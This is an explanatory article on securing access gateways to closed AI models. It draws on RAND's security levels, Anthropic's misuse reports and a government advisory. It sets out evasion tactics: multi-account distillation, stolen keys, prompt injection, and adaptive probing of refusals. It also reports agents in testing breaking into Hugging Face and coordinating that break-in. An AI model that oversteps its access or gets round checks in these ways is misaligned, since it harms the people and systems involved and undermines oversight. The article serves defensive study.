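# Access gateways for AI model weights and audit logs under hostile use

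## What an access gateway is and what it protects

An access gateway is the component that every outside request to a closed AI model, its weights or its usage records must pass through. It decides whether to allow each request, applies limits and records the request. Companies that keep their models closed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, let customers use a model without giving them a copy, and they enforce this at the gateway.

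Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer. The American research organisation RAND estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and the inference server is the machine that holds the weights and does this computing.

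Clients never log in to that machine. Their software sends prompts through an application programming interface (API), a published set of commands that one program can send to another, and receives text in reply. The gateway sits between the API's public address and the inference server. A client may be a person, a company, an auditor or an AI agent acting for any of them. Providers measure prompts and replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

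### Three assets behind the gate

A developer cannot recall its model weights once a thief has copied them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It contrasts these with what a thief would still need, which is the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. Thiergart argued in a talk on data centres (*Security*, 2025) that the thief can also strip out the safety training the developer added before release. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to prepare AI laboratories for attacks by states.

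A single answer is not a leak when it reaches the client that paid for it, but answers become a danger as they accumulate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the same task force, lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them to reverse-engineer the model or to distil it, which means training another model on its answers. Many models also write intermediate text before they answer, and providers withhold some or all of it. This protected reasoning lays out the steps towards an answer, so an imitator can learn more from it than from the answer alone. RAND had already named learning from "explanation traces" as one of the newer distillation techniques.

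The logs record who asked what and when, and how the gateway responded. A leaked log exposes clients' prompts, which may contain source code, contracts or medical details. It also shows an attacker which requests triggered a check and which got past. Even if a log never leaks, an intruder can delete the entries that are evidence of a theft.

The three assets can leak together. RAND describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious process read memory left behind by another program on the same machine. That memory might hold weights or a model's answers to another user.

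### The path of one request

When a company's program sends a question to a closed model, the gateway first authenticates the request by checking its credential, usually a secret key, and finding the account the key belongs to. This proves only that the sender has the key, so a thief with a stolen key passes as easily as the owner. RAND's list of attacks has a category for compromised credentials.

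The gateway next checks authorisation by looking up which models and functions the account may use, including whether it may fine-tune a model (train it further on the client's own data). It then applies a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens a client may use in a given time. The gateway adds the request to the account's running total and refuses or delays it if the total is too high. If authentication identified the wrong account, the gateway counts the request against the wrong total.

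The input check uses software, sometimes backed by human reviewers, to look for signs of a malicious query in the prompt and block or flag what it finds. RAND also suggests that the provider put a secret prefix before the client's text, so the client doesn't fully control what the model reads. After these steps, the prompt reaches the inference server, which computes an answer.

On the way back, the output check removes anything the provider withholds from clients, including protected reasoning. The gateway then logs the request, the answer and its own decisions before releasing the answer to the client. If it released the answer first, a crash or deliberate interruption could leave no record of it. The gateway should also log refused requests, because a run of refusals is often the first sign that someone is probing it. Services that stream answers word by word cannot follow this order strictly.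 They check and log fragments, so the client may already have the first half of an answer when a later fragment fails the check.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that sees every request predates AI services by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel working for the US Air Force on computers shared by users who were not all cleared for everything on them. Earlier defences had put a barrier around the machine and its users. The panel instead assumed that a malicious user already had legitimate access, as a hostile client with a valid API key does.

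Its answer was the reference monitor. Picture a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, a program, a device). Each cell lists what that subject may do with that object: read it, write to it, execute it. A mechanism compares every attempted access with the table. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it, with no exempt path.
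3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The wording has hardly changed since. The US standards institute NIST repeats all three in its catalogue of security controls, as AC-25. But CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the entry, shows that none of the catalogue's baselines includes the control, not even the high one.

Anderson had a practical reason for requiring the monitor to be small. The usual way to judge a system was to hire a "tiger team" to break in. If the team succeeded, the owner could repair the flaws it had found, but had no assurance that it had found them all. A failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown, and no known team had failed. Anderson's example of a system that met none of the requirements was Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the confinement lapsed whenever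 the operating system acted on the user's behalf. One could call the operating system itself the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and attackers had already broken into it repeatedly.

For a model API, the requirement that the gateway is always invoked is probably the easiest to break. RAND's attack list includes many ways to bypass the gateway, such as a forgotten backup of the weights, an old login scheme that nobody maintains, and the "break glass" access that administrators or lawyers keep for emergencies. Protection from tampering means that clients, most employees and a compromised inference server cannot change the gateway's code, rules or keys.

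A model API does worst on the requirement to be small. RAND judges that standard machine-learning software such as PyTorch and CUDA has too many dependencies, or is too flexible, to be reliably secure. The input and output checks are often trained models themselves, and nobody knows how to test a trained model completely. A designer can still keep a small core that verifies credentials, counts usage and blocks requests, and treat the classifiers around it as fallible. Security engineers disagree over whether one core should handle all the traffic or several should share it.

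Anderson discussed a machine that only answers database queries, which is close to a model API. The panel thought existing hardware could make such a machine secure if the monitor checked every reference to the data and users could not program the machine. The main remaining risk was a trap door planted by someone who built or maintained the system. A model that only takes in and returns text fits this description fairly well, but one that can run code fits it much less well. RAND cites MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python programs. An attacker wrote prompts that made it generate code exposing the application's own settings, which amounted to programming the machine, something Anderson's query system was supposed to prevent.

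A more basic mismatch is that a reference monitor controls access to existing objects, while a model's answer does not exist to be labelled until the model generates it. The table can record that a client may query a model, but that one entry covers both a harmless question and the ten-thousandth question in a campaign to copy the model. Anderson also left authentication, physical protection and secure communications outside the concept and assumed they were in place. The operator of a public API can hardly assume that clients' identities are known.

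### How much a client may see

Security researchers classify access by how much of the model it exposes. Black-box access gives the client only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. White-box access exposes all the weights and internals, so the client can trace how an answer arises or change the model. Commercial APIs sometimes go beyond black-box access. RAND's description of a public API includes token probabilities and fine-tuning by customers. Fine-tuning fits none of the three labels well, because the client changes the model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

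Structured access is the policy of granting these powers selectively instead of publishing the weights or shutting outsiders out. The US telecommunications agency NTIA considered it as one way to restrict the spread of powerful models. In NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a structured access regime would determine who may perform specific tasks such as inference or fine-tuning. OpenAI described a similar practice in October 2023, saying it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). OpenAI named one exception, its partner Microsoft, which received weights.

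The policy depends on the fact that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the weights freely, as RAND points out. A copy-resistant interface can therefore serve nearly everyone, including the developer's own staff.

### Copying the file and copying the behaviour

Weight exfiltration means copying the weights themselves out of the developer's systems, which gives the attacker the original model. The closest public examples are leaks. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites the spread of Meta's language model online in March 2023 and a leak that the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

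Model extraction recovers part of a model, or its abilities, from its answers alone. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary API access to recover several OpenAI models' embedding matrices, the tables of numbers that link tokens to a model's internal calculations. How far the method could go was still an open question in 2024, and the experts RAND interviewed rated extraction of the weights anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND drew a warning from mobile phones, where anyone who could run an early authentication algorithm often enough could recover its secret key, although its designers had built it to prevent that. Distillation doesn't require recovering the weights, because the imitator trains a new model to behave like the old one. RAND lists distillation separately, but the broad sense of model extraction includes it because it also works from answers alone.

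The two kinds of theft need different defences. Exfiltration requires moving an enormous file, so defenders can watch for the transfer, and an egress cap, which limits outgoing data, is useful. Extraction uses ordinary requests from accounts in good standing, which the gateway lets through.

### RAND's levels and what came after them

RAND based its report on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and on published evidence of real attacks. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen credentials to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another, because each can be a separate route to the same weights.

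It then defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably withstand. Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it, and several of the added measures apply directly to the gateway.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access log; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of weight copies |
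| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights; blocking of suspicious queries; a cap on inferences per credential |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Output checks; hardware protection for logs; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; constant inference time |

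RAND's urgent recommendations to developers included centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces to the weights against exfiltration. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces make this disagreement less important, because a researcher who can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it poses less risk.

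These levels measure how hard the weights are to steal. RAND left the misuse of legitimate APIs outside its scope, so a high level doesn't indicate what a paying client can get the model to do. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and Thiergart personally estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

RAND last revised the report in June 2024, adding acknowledgments, correcting formatting and expanding one appendix. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, which someone can reveal in a short conversation. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines a parallel set of five levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues took the name SL5 from RAND and began to turn it into detailed requirements. Their March 2026 draft describes a network for development,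 training and internal use that has no connection to any outside network, so it cannot host a public API. In 2025, Thiergart had already listed whether inference could continue at SL5 at all as an open problem.

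## How the design changes when the client is hostile

Engineers mostly design for accidents, in which parts fail, messages go missing and users mistype. In their mid-1990s essay *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham called designing for accidents "programming Murphy's computer". (Ross Anderson of Cambridge is not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 study.) Satan's computer is controlled by an intelligent opponent, who makes it go wrong in the most damaging way at the worst moment.

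A bank card is a simple example. One of Britain's largest banks wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy. The bank did not tie the PIN to the account number. Years of honest use might not have revealed the flaw, because an accident would almost never put a stranger's valid account number next to a working PIN. A criminal with a card-writing machine changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money.

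### Cooperative and hostile clients

A cooperative client may send malformed requests, retry too fast, overrun its quota or publish its own key by accident, but these mistakes do not depend on where the gateway is weak. After a refusal, it slows down, corrects the request or asks for help. A hostile client seeks what the operator means to withhold and changes its behaviour in response to the controls, for example by varying a refused request to find out what would get through.

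Suppose a check wrongly passes one in 10,000 of the requests it should stop. A cooperative client that accidentally makes ten forbidden requests a year has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting any through that year, and would have no reason to try again. A hostile client can keep varying its requests until one passes, which takes 10,000 attempts on average, and then reuse that version with a success rate close to 100%.

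A gateway has to plan for both malice and carelessness, because hostile clients can get their access from careless ones. Anderson and Bond recall protocol designers debating which of the two to plan for, and whether to protect against insiders as well as outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, most of the compromised access that fraudulent resellers sell comes from legitimate customers who had left their keys exposed in public code, mobile apps or chatbots. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and outsiders cannot check most of its attributions, but few other public accounts describe hostile clients in such detail.

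### Who the hostile clients are

A customer who breaks the terms has a real account and may pay every bill. The provider has some leverage over such a customer because it can close the account and perhaps sue.

A user of stolen credentials has much less to lose. According to Anthropic, the holder of a stolen key can sell it, use computing power at someone else's expense, and hide their identity, because the provider attributes the activity to the key's owner. One group of extortionists used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

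An outside account can also receive stolen weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker creates fake accounts to collect them. These accounts can send innocent prompts, so they could pass any check on what clients ask for.

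An auditor is granted deeper access than a customer from the start. The auditor may be malicious, or an intruder may have taken over an honest auditor's systems. The two cases look the same at the gateway. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to get access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

The remaining kind of hostile client is an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It can be hostile without anyone intending harm, because hostility is defined here by what a client does. If a control stands between the agent and a finished task, the agent may look for a way round it as the next step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.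 OpenAI called the break-in an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of that AI evaluation organisation and an outside contractor, also found that the agents had coordinated the break-in.

A third party can also make an honest customer's agent send hostile requests with a genuine key, so vetting the customer is not enough to vet the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation, because the harm comes from an action the agent was able to take. A key that covers only the functions the agent's task needs,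 and that expires when the task ends, limits the damage whether the agent overreached by itself or followed planted instructions.

### Five controls and their premises

Each of the gateway's main controls rests on a premise that cooperative clients satisfy without trying.

| Control | Premise that holds for a cooperative client | How a hostile client breaks it | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The sender is the account's owner | Uses a stolen key or a false identity | A way to cut off a key once someone notices the theft |
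| Rate limits | One client has one running total and slows down when told | Spreads requests over many accounts | A cost in money and effort for each extra account |
| Isolation | The client uses only the entrance provided | Tries suppliers, evaluators and other connected systems | Protection against direct attack |
| Output checks | A harmful answer looks harmful by itself | Divides the aim among harmless answers, or hides data in ordinary text | Blocking of crude and familiar attempts |
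| Logs | The account in the entry belongs to the sender, and nobody alters the entry | Acts under another name, or gets an insider to delete entries | Evidence for a later investigation, if it survives |

When an attacker steals credentials, the logs tend to fail too, because they record the attacker's requests under the owner's name, even if every other detail is accurate. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who collected exposed keys and ran a month-long campaign using only these stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic.

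A rate limit works only as well as the server's separate method of identifying clients. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the error "429 Too Many Requests" but leaves open how a server identifies the user or counts requests. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a working draft, specifies how a server can tell clients what remains of their quota, and states that these messages are not a form of access control and do not stop a client from sending more requests. Anthropic attributes over 400,000 requests in 20 days to the Chinese company Xiaomi, spread over more than 1,500 accounts. That is about 13 requests per account per day, too few for any sensible per-user limit to block.

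The provider's partners also hold keys, which is a less obvious weakness in isolation. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked got into an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and took the vendor's production keys for several AI providers. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model and that all of them failed.

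Output checks that judge answers one at a time have trouble catching harm that no single answer reveals. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

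A control that a hostile client can evade may still be worth having. Rinberg and colleagues argue that any detector forces a thief either to move quickly and get caught or to move slowly enough to escape notice. If the slow route takes years, the stolen model may be worth little by the time the thief has all of it. The same reasoning applies to rate limits and account checks, but only if evading them uses up something the attacker cannot easily replace.

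### What the attacker learns from a refusal

Anderson and Needham warned designers not to let an opponent use their system as an oracle, a machine that answers the opponent's questions about a secret. A gateway can hardly avoid this. The client learns from each refusal or answer whether that version of the request crossed the boundary, and may learn from an error message which check fired. An attacker with many accounts can also compare those that were banned with those that survived and guess what led to the bans.

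Anthropic caught one AI laboratory testing ways to extract Claude's protected reasoning. The laboratory sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Staff at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's better-guarded Fable model and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Strengthening one model's safeguards doesn't help much if an older model with weaker safeguards is nearly as useful to the attacker.

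Attackers can now use AI to automate the work of adapting to defenses, which used to require patient people. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild and retest it until nothing flagged it. The group targeted antivirus software, but attackers could run the same loop against any control that quickly shows whether an attempt succeeded.

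Tests on fixed traffic don't show how a defence performs against an attacker who adapts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a test of two published defences against two attack programs that revise their prompts as they go, using a standard set of harmful requests. A guard that had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker could adapt. Narisetty and colleagues describe a similar result for prompt injection, from another team's study of twelve defences. Attack success was near zero in the original reports for most of the twelve, but attackers who designed around the defence beat most of them over 90% of the time.

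A hostile client can greatly improve its chances by repeating an attack. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some of the test cases were probably much harder than others. Even so, an attacker who made a hundred attempts was about thirteen times as likely to succeed as one who made a single attempt.

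Some evidence suggests that simple fixed rules hold up better. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system outside the model that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. It cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6%. They used one small open model and one hand-written attack, and did not test a stronger automated attack, so they claim only that the result is consistent with such rules being harder to get around. It also fits Anderson's 1972 preference for a small mechanism that people can check completely. But Progent can rely on a list of permitted actions, and nobody can write such a list for the text a model may produce.

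Providers should test a control with people who know how it works, give them many attempts, and let them change tactics after each one. A block rate measured on past traffic mainly shows how well the control worked against the attackers in that traffic.

### Helpful errors and silence

A developer whose program hits a limit needs to know which limit it was and how long to wait. Under the draft by Polli and colleagues, a server can name the policies a client has exceeded, so a well-written program can adjust its request rate. The draft also defines an error for an abnormal pattern of requests, whether malicious or unintentional. This error helps an honest developer discover that a program is stuck in a loop, but it also reveals to a hostile client that the provider has noticed it, and possibly which policy it triggered.

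Even an ordinary counter can leak information. Polli and colleagues warn that if failed login attempts count against a quota, a malicious client could use those attempts to learn about another user's traffic.

Refusing requests silently also has drawbacks. Keranen, writing about a protocol for small networked devices, notes that a server under attack may do better to drop requests without replying, but that well-behaved clients will then probably retry. If a model API did this, an honest user would likewise be unable to tell a safety refusal from a broken connection.

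A reasonable compromise is to sort errors by what they disclose. The gateway can give exact errors for quotas, billing, expired keys and malformed requests, because the provider already documents those rules. It can return one generic refusal for all decisions by safety classifiers and abuse detectors, and support staff can explain more to users who verify their identity. The provider can also delay bans. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole operation, instead of banning accounts one by one. This gives the attacker less to compare, but some accounts may keep collecting answers until the provider acts.

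None of this hides whether an attempt worked. The laboratory that sent twelve thousand trial requests could see whether the answers contained the reasoning. The wording of errors therefore probably matters less than how many attempts a client gets and how much money or effort each one takes.

### Hard cases

An authorised penetration tester, hired by the operator to break in, sends the same traffic as an attacker but has permission to seek what the contract covers. The gateway can distinguish the two only by a record that ties a particular account to a scope and a set of dates. The controls should stay on during the test, or the tester will be examining a different system from the one attackers face. The response can change, so that an alert goes to the person supervising the test instead of triggering a ban. Permission has to be tied to specific work, because the same person may do authorised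 and criminal work against the same target. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had infiltrated.

A provider can't assume that each client is one party, because a reseller may serve both harmless and hostile customers. Anthropic found a relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. If the provider classifies the whole account as hostile, it may cut off harmless users, but if it goes by the account's average traffic, it will miss the dangerous customer. The provider can require the reseller to label each request with its end user, but a dishonest reseller can invent the labels.

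The intermediary may also be the dishonest party. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. They wrote their prompts for ordinary purposes, so checking individual prompts would have missed the hostile use, which was what Moonshot did with the answers.

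The hardest client to classify is a researcher whose probing looks like extraction. Studying how a model responds to thousands of slightly different prompts is normal research, and distillation is a legitimate training method when the model's owner allows it. Either may produce the same requests as a hostile client. Anthropic had a similar problem in biology and concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both helpful and harmful uses. For its strongest biological capabilities, it now favours trusted-user programmes, which base access on the person and the institution rather than the request.

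Such programmes can also treat honest researchers unfairly in another way. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats governments, independent evaluators and security researchers as groups that need different kinds of access. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. Some security researchers say they don't understand what kind of access they have received. A researcher whom a gateway has wrongly marked as an extractor needs a person to appeal to, because further attempts to prove through the gateway that the work is harmless will look like more probing.

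## Establishing who is behind a request

Authentication confirms to the gateway that a credential is valid, and authorisation determines what the account may do. Identification is separate from both and establishes which person or organisation is behind the request. A provider can get any one of the three right and still get the others wrong.

Suppose a gateway receives a request to find flaws in a piece of software, sent with a security firm's key. If a thief has copied the key, authentication succeeds but the gateway attributes the request to the wrong party. If a criminal opened the account with forged company papers, the registered owner is using the key, but the provider is wrong about who that owner is. If the firm is genuine but its contract covers only ordinary coding help, the gateway should refuse the request even though it has identified the firm correctly. Replacing a stolen key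 takes minutes and locks the thief out, but replacing a fictitious company's key does not lock out the criminal who registered it.

Authorisation is the easiest of the three to make strict, because the provider writes the rules. It can limit each key to the functions a customer needs and require two people to approve the most sensitive permissions, such as access to the weights. Identification is the hardest, because the provider has to trust the outside organisations that issue the evidence, such as passports, company registers and bank cards.

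### What a stolen credential is worth

An API key is a long random string that the client's software sends with every request. The key itself isn't tied to a machine or a person, so a thief can use a copy from anywhere until someone cancels it. Anthropic tracked one criminal who used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and scan them for keys and other secrets. A provider can limit what a thief can do with a key by restricting it to certain network addresses or capping its spending.

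A thief who copies a short-lived token loses access when it expires, unless the thief also has the credential that obtains new ones. The client's software gets the token by proving its identity to a login service. The token is a signed statement naming the account, the permitted functions and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away, and the gateway checks the signature and expiry time on each request. Even an hour may be enough to do harm. Anthropic describes one break-in that went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, attackers took more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Cancelling a token early is awkward, because a gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires.

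Mutual TLS lets a client prove its identity without sending a secret. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server proves its identity, using a certificate that ties its name to a public key. With mutual TLS, the client also has a certificate and uses the matching private key to sign data unique to that connection, so someone who reads the gateway's logs finds no credential to reuse. A thief who breaks into the client's computer can still copy the private key if it is stored as an ordinary file, and use it until the certificate expires or the provider revokes it. Another weakness arises when the encrypted connection ends at a machine in front of the gateway, as it often does in large services. That machine passes the client's name to the gateway as a line of text, so an intruder who can reach the gateway directly can supply any name.

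A hardware-bound key stays inside a chip, either in the computer or in a small device that plugs into it. The chip signs what it receives and has no command for exporting the key, so a thief needs the device and usually its PIN. An attacker who controls the owner's computer can still wait for a login and then send requests through that computer, or copy the token the login produced. The attacker may also be able to enrol another device, so the enrolment procedure needs as much protection as the key. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group automated the registration of its own devices in its victims' organisations.

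These measures do little against a customer who sells access. Such a customer can give buyers copies of an API key or a private key file, or keep issuing them fresh tokens. If the key is bound to hardware, the customer can leave the device plugged in and run a relay, a server that accepts buyers' requests and forwards them under the customer's name. Each request then arrives with a valid signature from the right device. Strong authentication still makes it harder for the customer to claim that someone stole the key.

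### Many accounts, one client

One party can also hold thousands of valid credentials, each for a different account. John Douceur analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which dealt with peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store each other's files. Such networks keep copies of a file on several machines to guard against bad ones, but the copies give no protection if one attacker runs all of those machines.

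Douceur asked how a participant could tell, without a central authority, that two identities belonged to different parties. One option is to set each claimant a task that uses computing power, storage or bandwidth. He showed that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ⌊ρ⌋ participants (ρ rounded down), so an attacker with a hundred times the resources can pass as a hundred participants. Even this limit holds only if the tester makes all claimants perform the task at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass the tests one after another with the same machine and create any number of identities. The other option is to accept newcomers whom existing participants vouch for, but an attacker with enough false identities inside can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, one party can always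 pose as several unless a trusted authority certifies identities.

The provider of a closed model decides who gets an account, but one attacker can still open many if the provider checks each application separately. The attacker can confirm the accounts in turn with one phone, or pay for them all with one bank card, unless the provider keeps a record and refuses reuse. A puzzle that software can solve does not limit the number of accounts either. A sign-up check does so only if passing it uses up something scarce or ties it to a single account, as when the provider accepts each passport only once.

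The attacker's cost of getting past per-account controls is roughly:

cost = N × p

Here N is the number of accounts and p is the price of one accepted identity, including failed attempts. If a false application costs $10 and the provider accepts one in five, p is $50. An attacker who wants Q answers in total and gets q from each account before it hits a limit or is banned needs N = Q/q accounts, so the cost is Q × p/q.

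Rate limits reduce the number of queries an attacker can make from each account, and identity checks raise the price of each account. A provider that halves the number of queries and doubles the price makes the attack four times as expensive. If accounts are almost free, the provider would have to set the limit below what honest customers need before the attacker noticed the expense. The attacker also pays usage fees, unless they are using someone else's key.

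### Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives real numbers for N and Q. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It said three Chinese AI labs had nevertheless obtained over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them to improve their own models.

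| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata, which Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
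| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It also compared the network addresses behind the accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts were identifiable because they shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

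The 24,000 accounts sent 16 million exchanges, an average of about 667 each. Anthropic did not publish how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month this would be about 22 a day, and an honest programmer working with an AI agent could plausibly send more. If Anthropic had cut off every account at 300 exchanges, the laboratories would have needed about 53,000 accounts, and many paying customers would have lost service.

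Identities would have had to be much more expensive to matter. At an illustrative $1 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $24,000, or about 0.15 cents per exchange. At $100 each, they would cost $2.4 million, about 3% of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. They would have to cost $3,250 each to match the training cost.

Usage also varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so each must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. A later campaign was more intensive still. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that, by Anthropic's count, operators the company linked to Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At the peak, that is up to 857 per account per day, more than the average account in the February disclosure sent in total. A daily cap of 100 exchanges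 per account would have slowed those accounts sharply, but the operators could have kept up the same traffic with 30,000 accounts.

Anthropic said the laboratories used commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude and other models, so they did not have to open all these accounts themselves. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, and replace each account that a provider bans. With resale, N × p overestimates what one laboratory pays, because the proxy service spreads the price of its accounts across all its customers.

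Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the most common routes to a fraudulent account. If these routes require less evidence or charge less, they determine the real value of p, however strict the checks are on everyone else.

It also built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. A provider that can link accounts can keep one running total for the whole group, which rate limits need to be effective. The links are only probable, because students on a university network share addresses and employees of one company share a payment method. It makes sense to slow down a suspected group first and ban it only when several independent signals agree.

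### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

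According to the agencies, the requests went through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and automatically obscure user details. The companies also used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that bypass regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among development teams. When a provider blocked one pathway, their software automatically switched to another. A developer that monitors only its own API therefore sees only part of such a campaign.

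The agencies recommend that US AI companies take three actions:

1. Detect anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Signs include usage out of proportion to a subscription, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and a single account with the throughput of a whole enterprise.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
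3. Share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, so that they can recognise a campaign that none of them sees whole.

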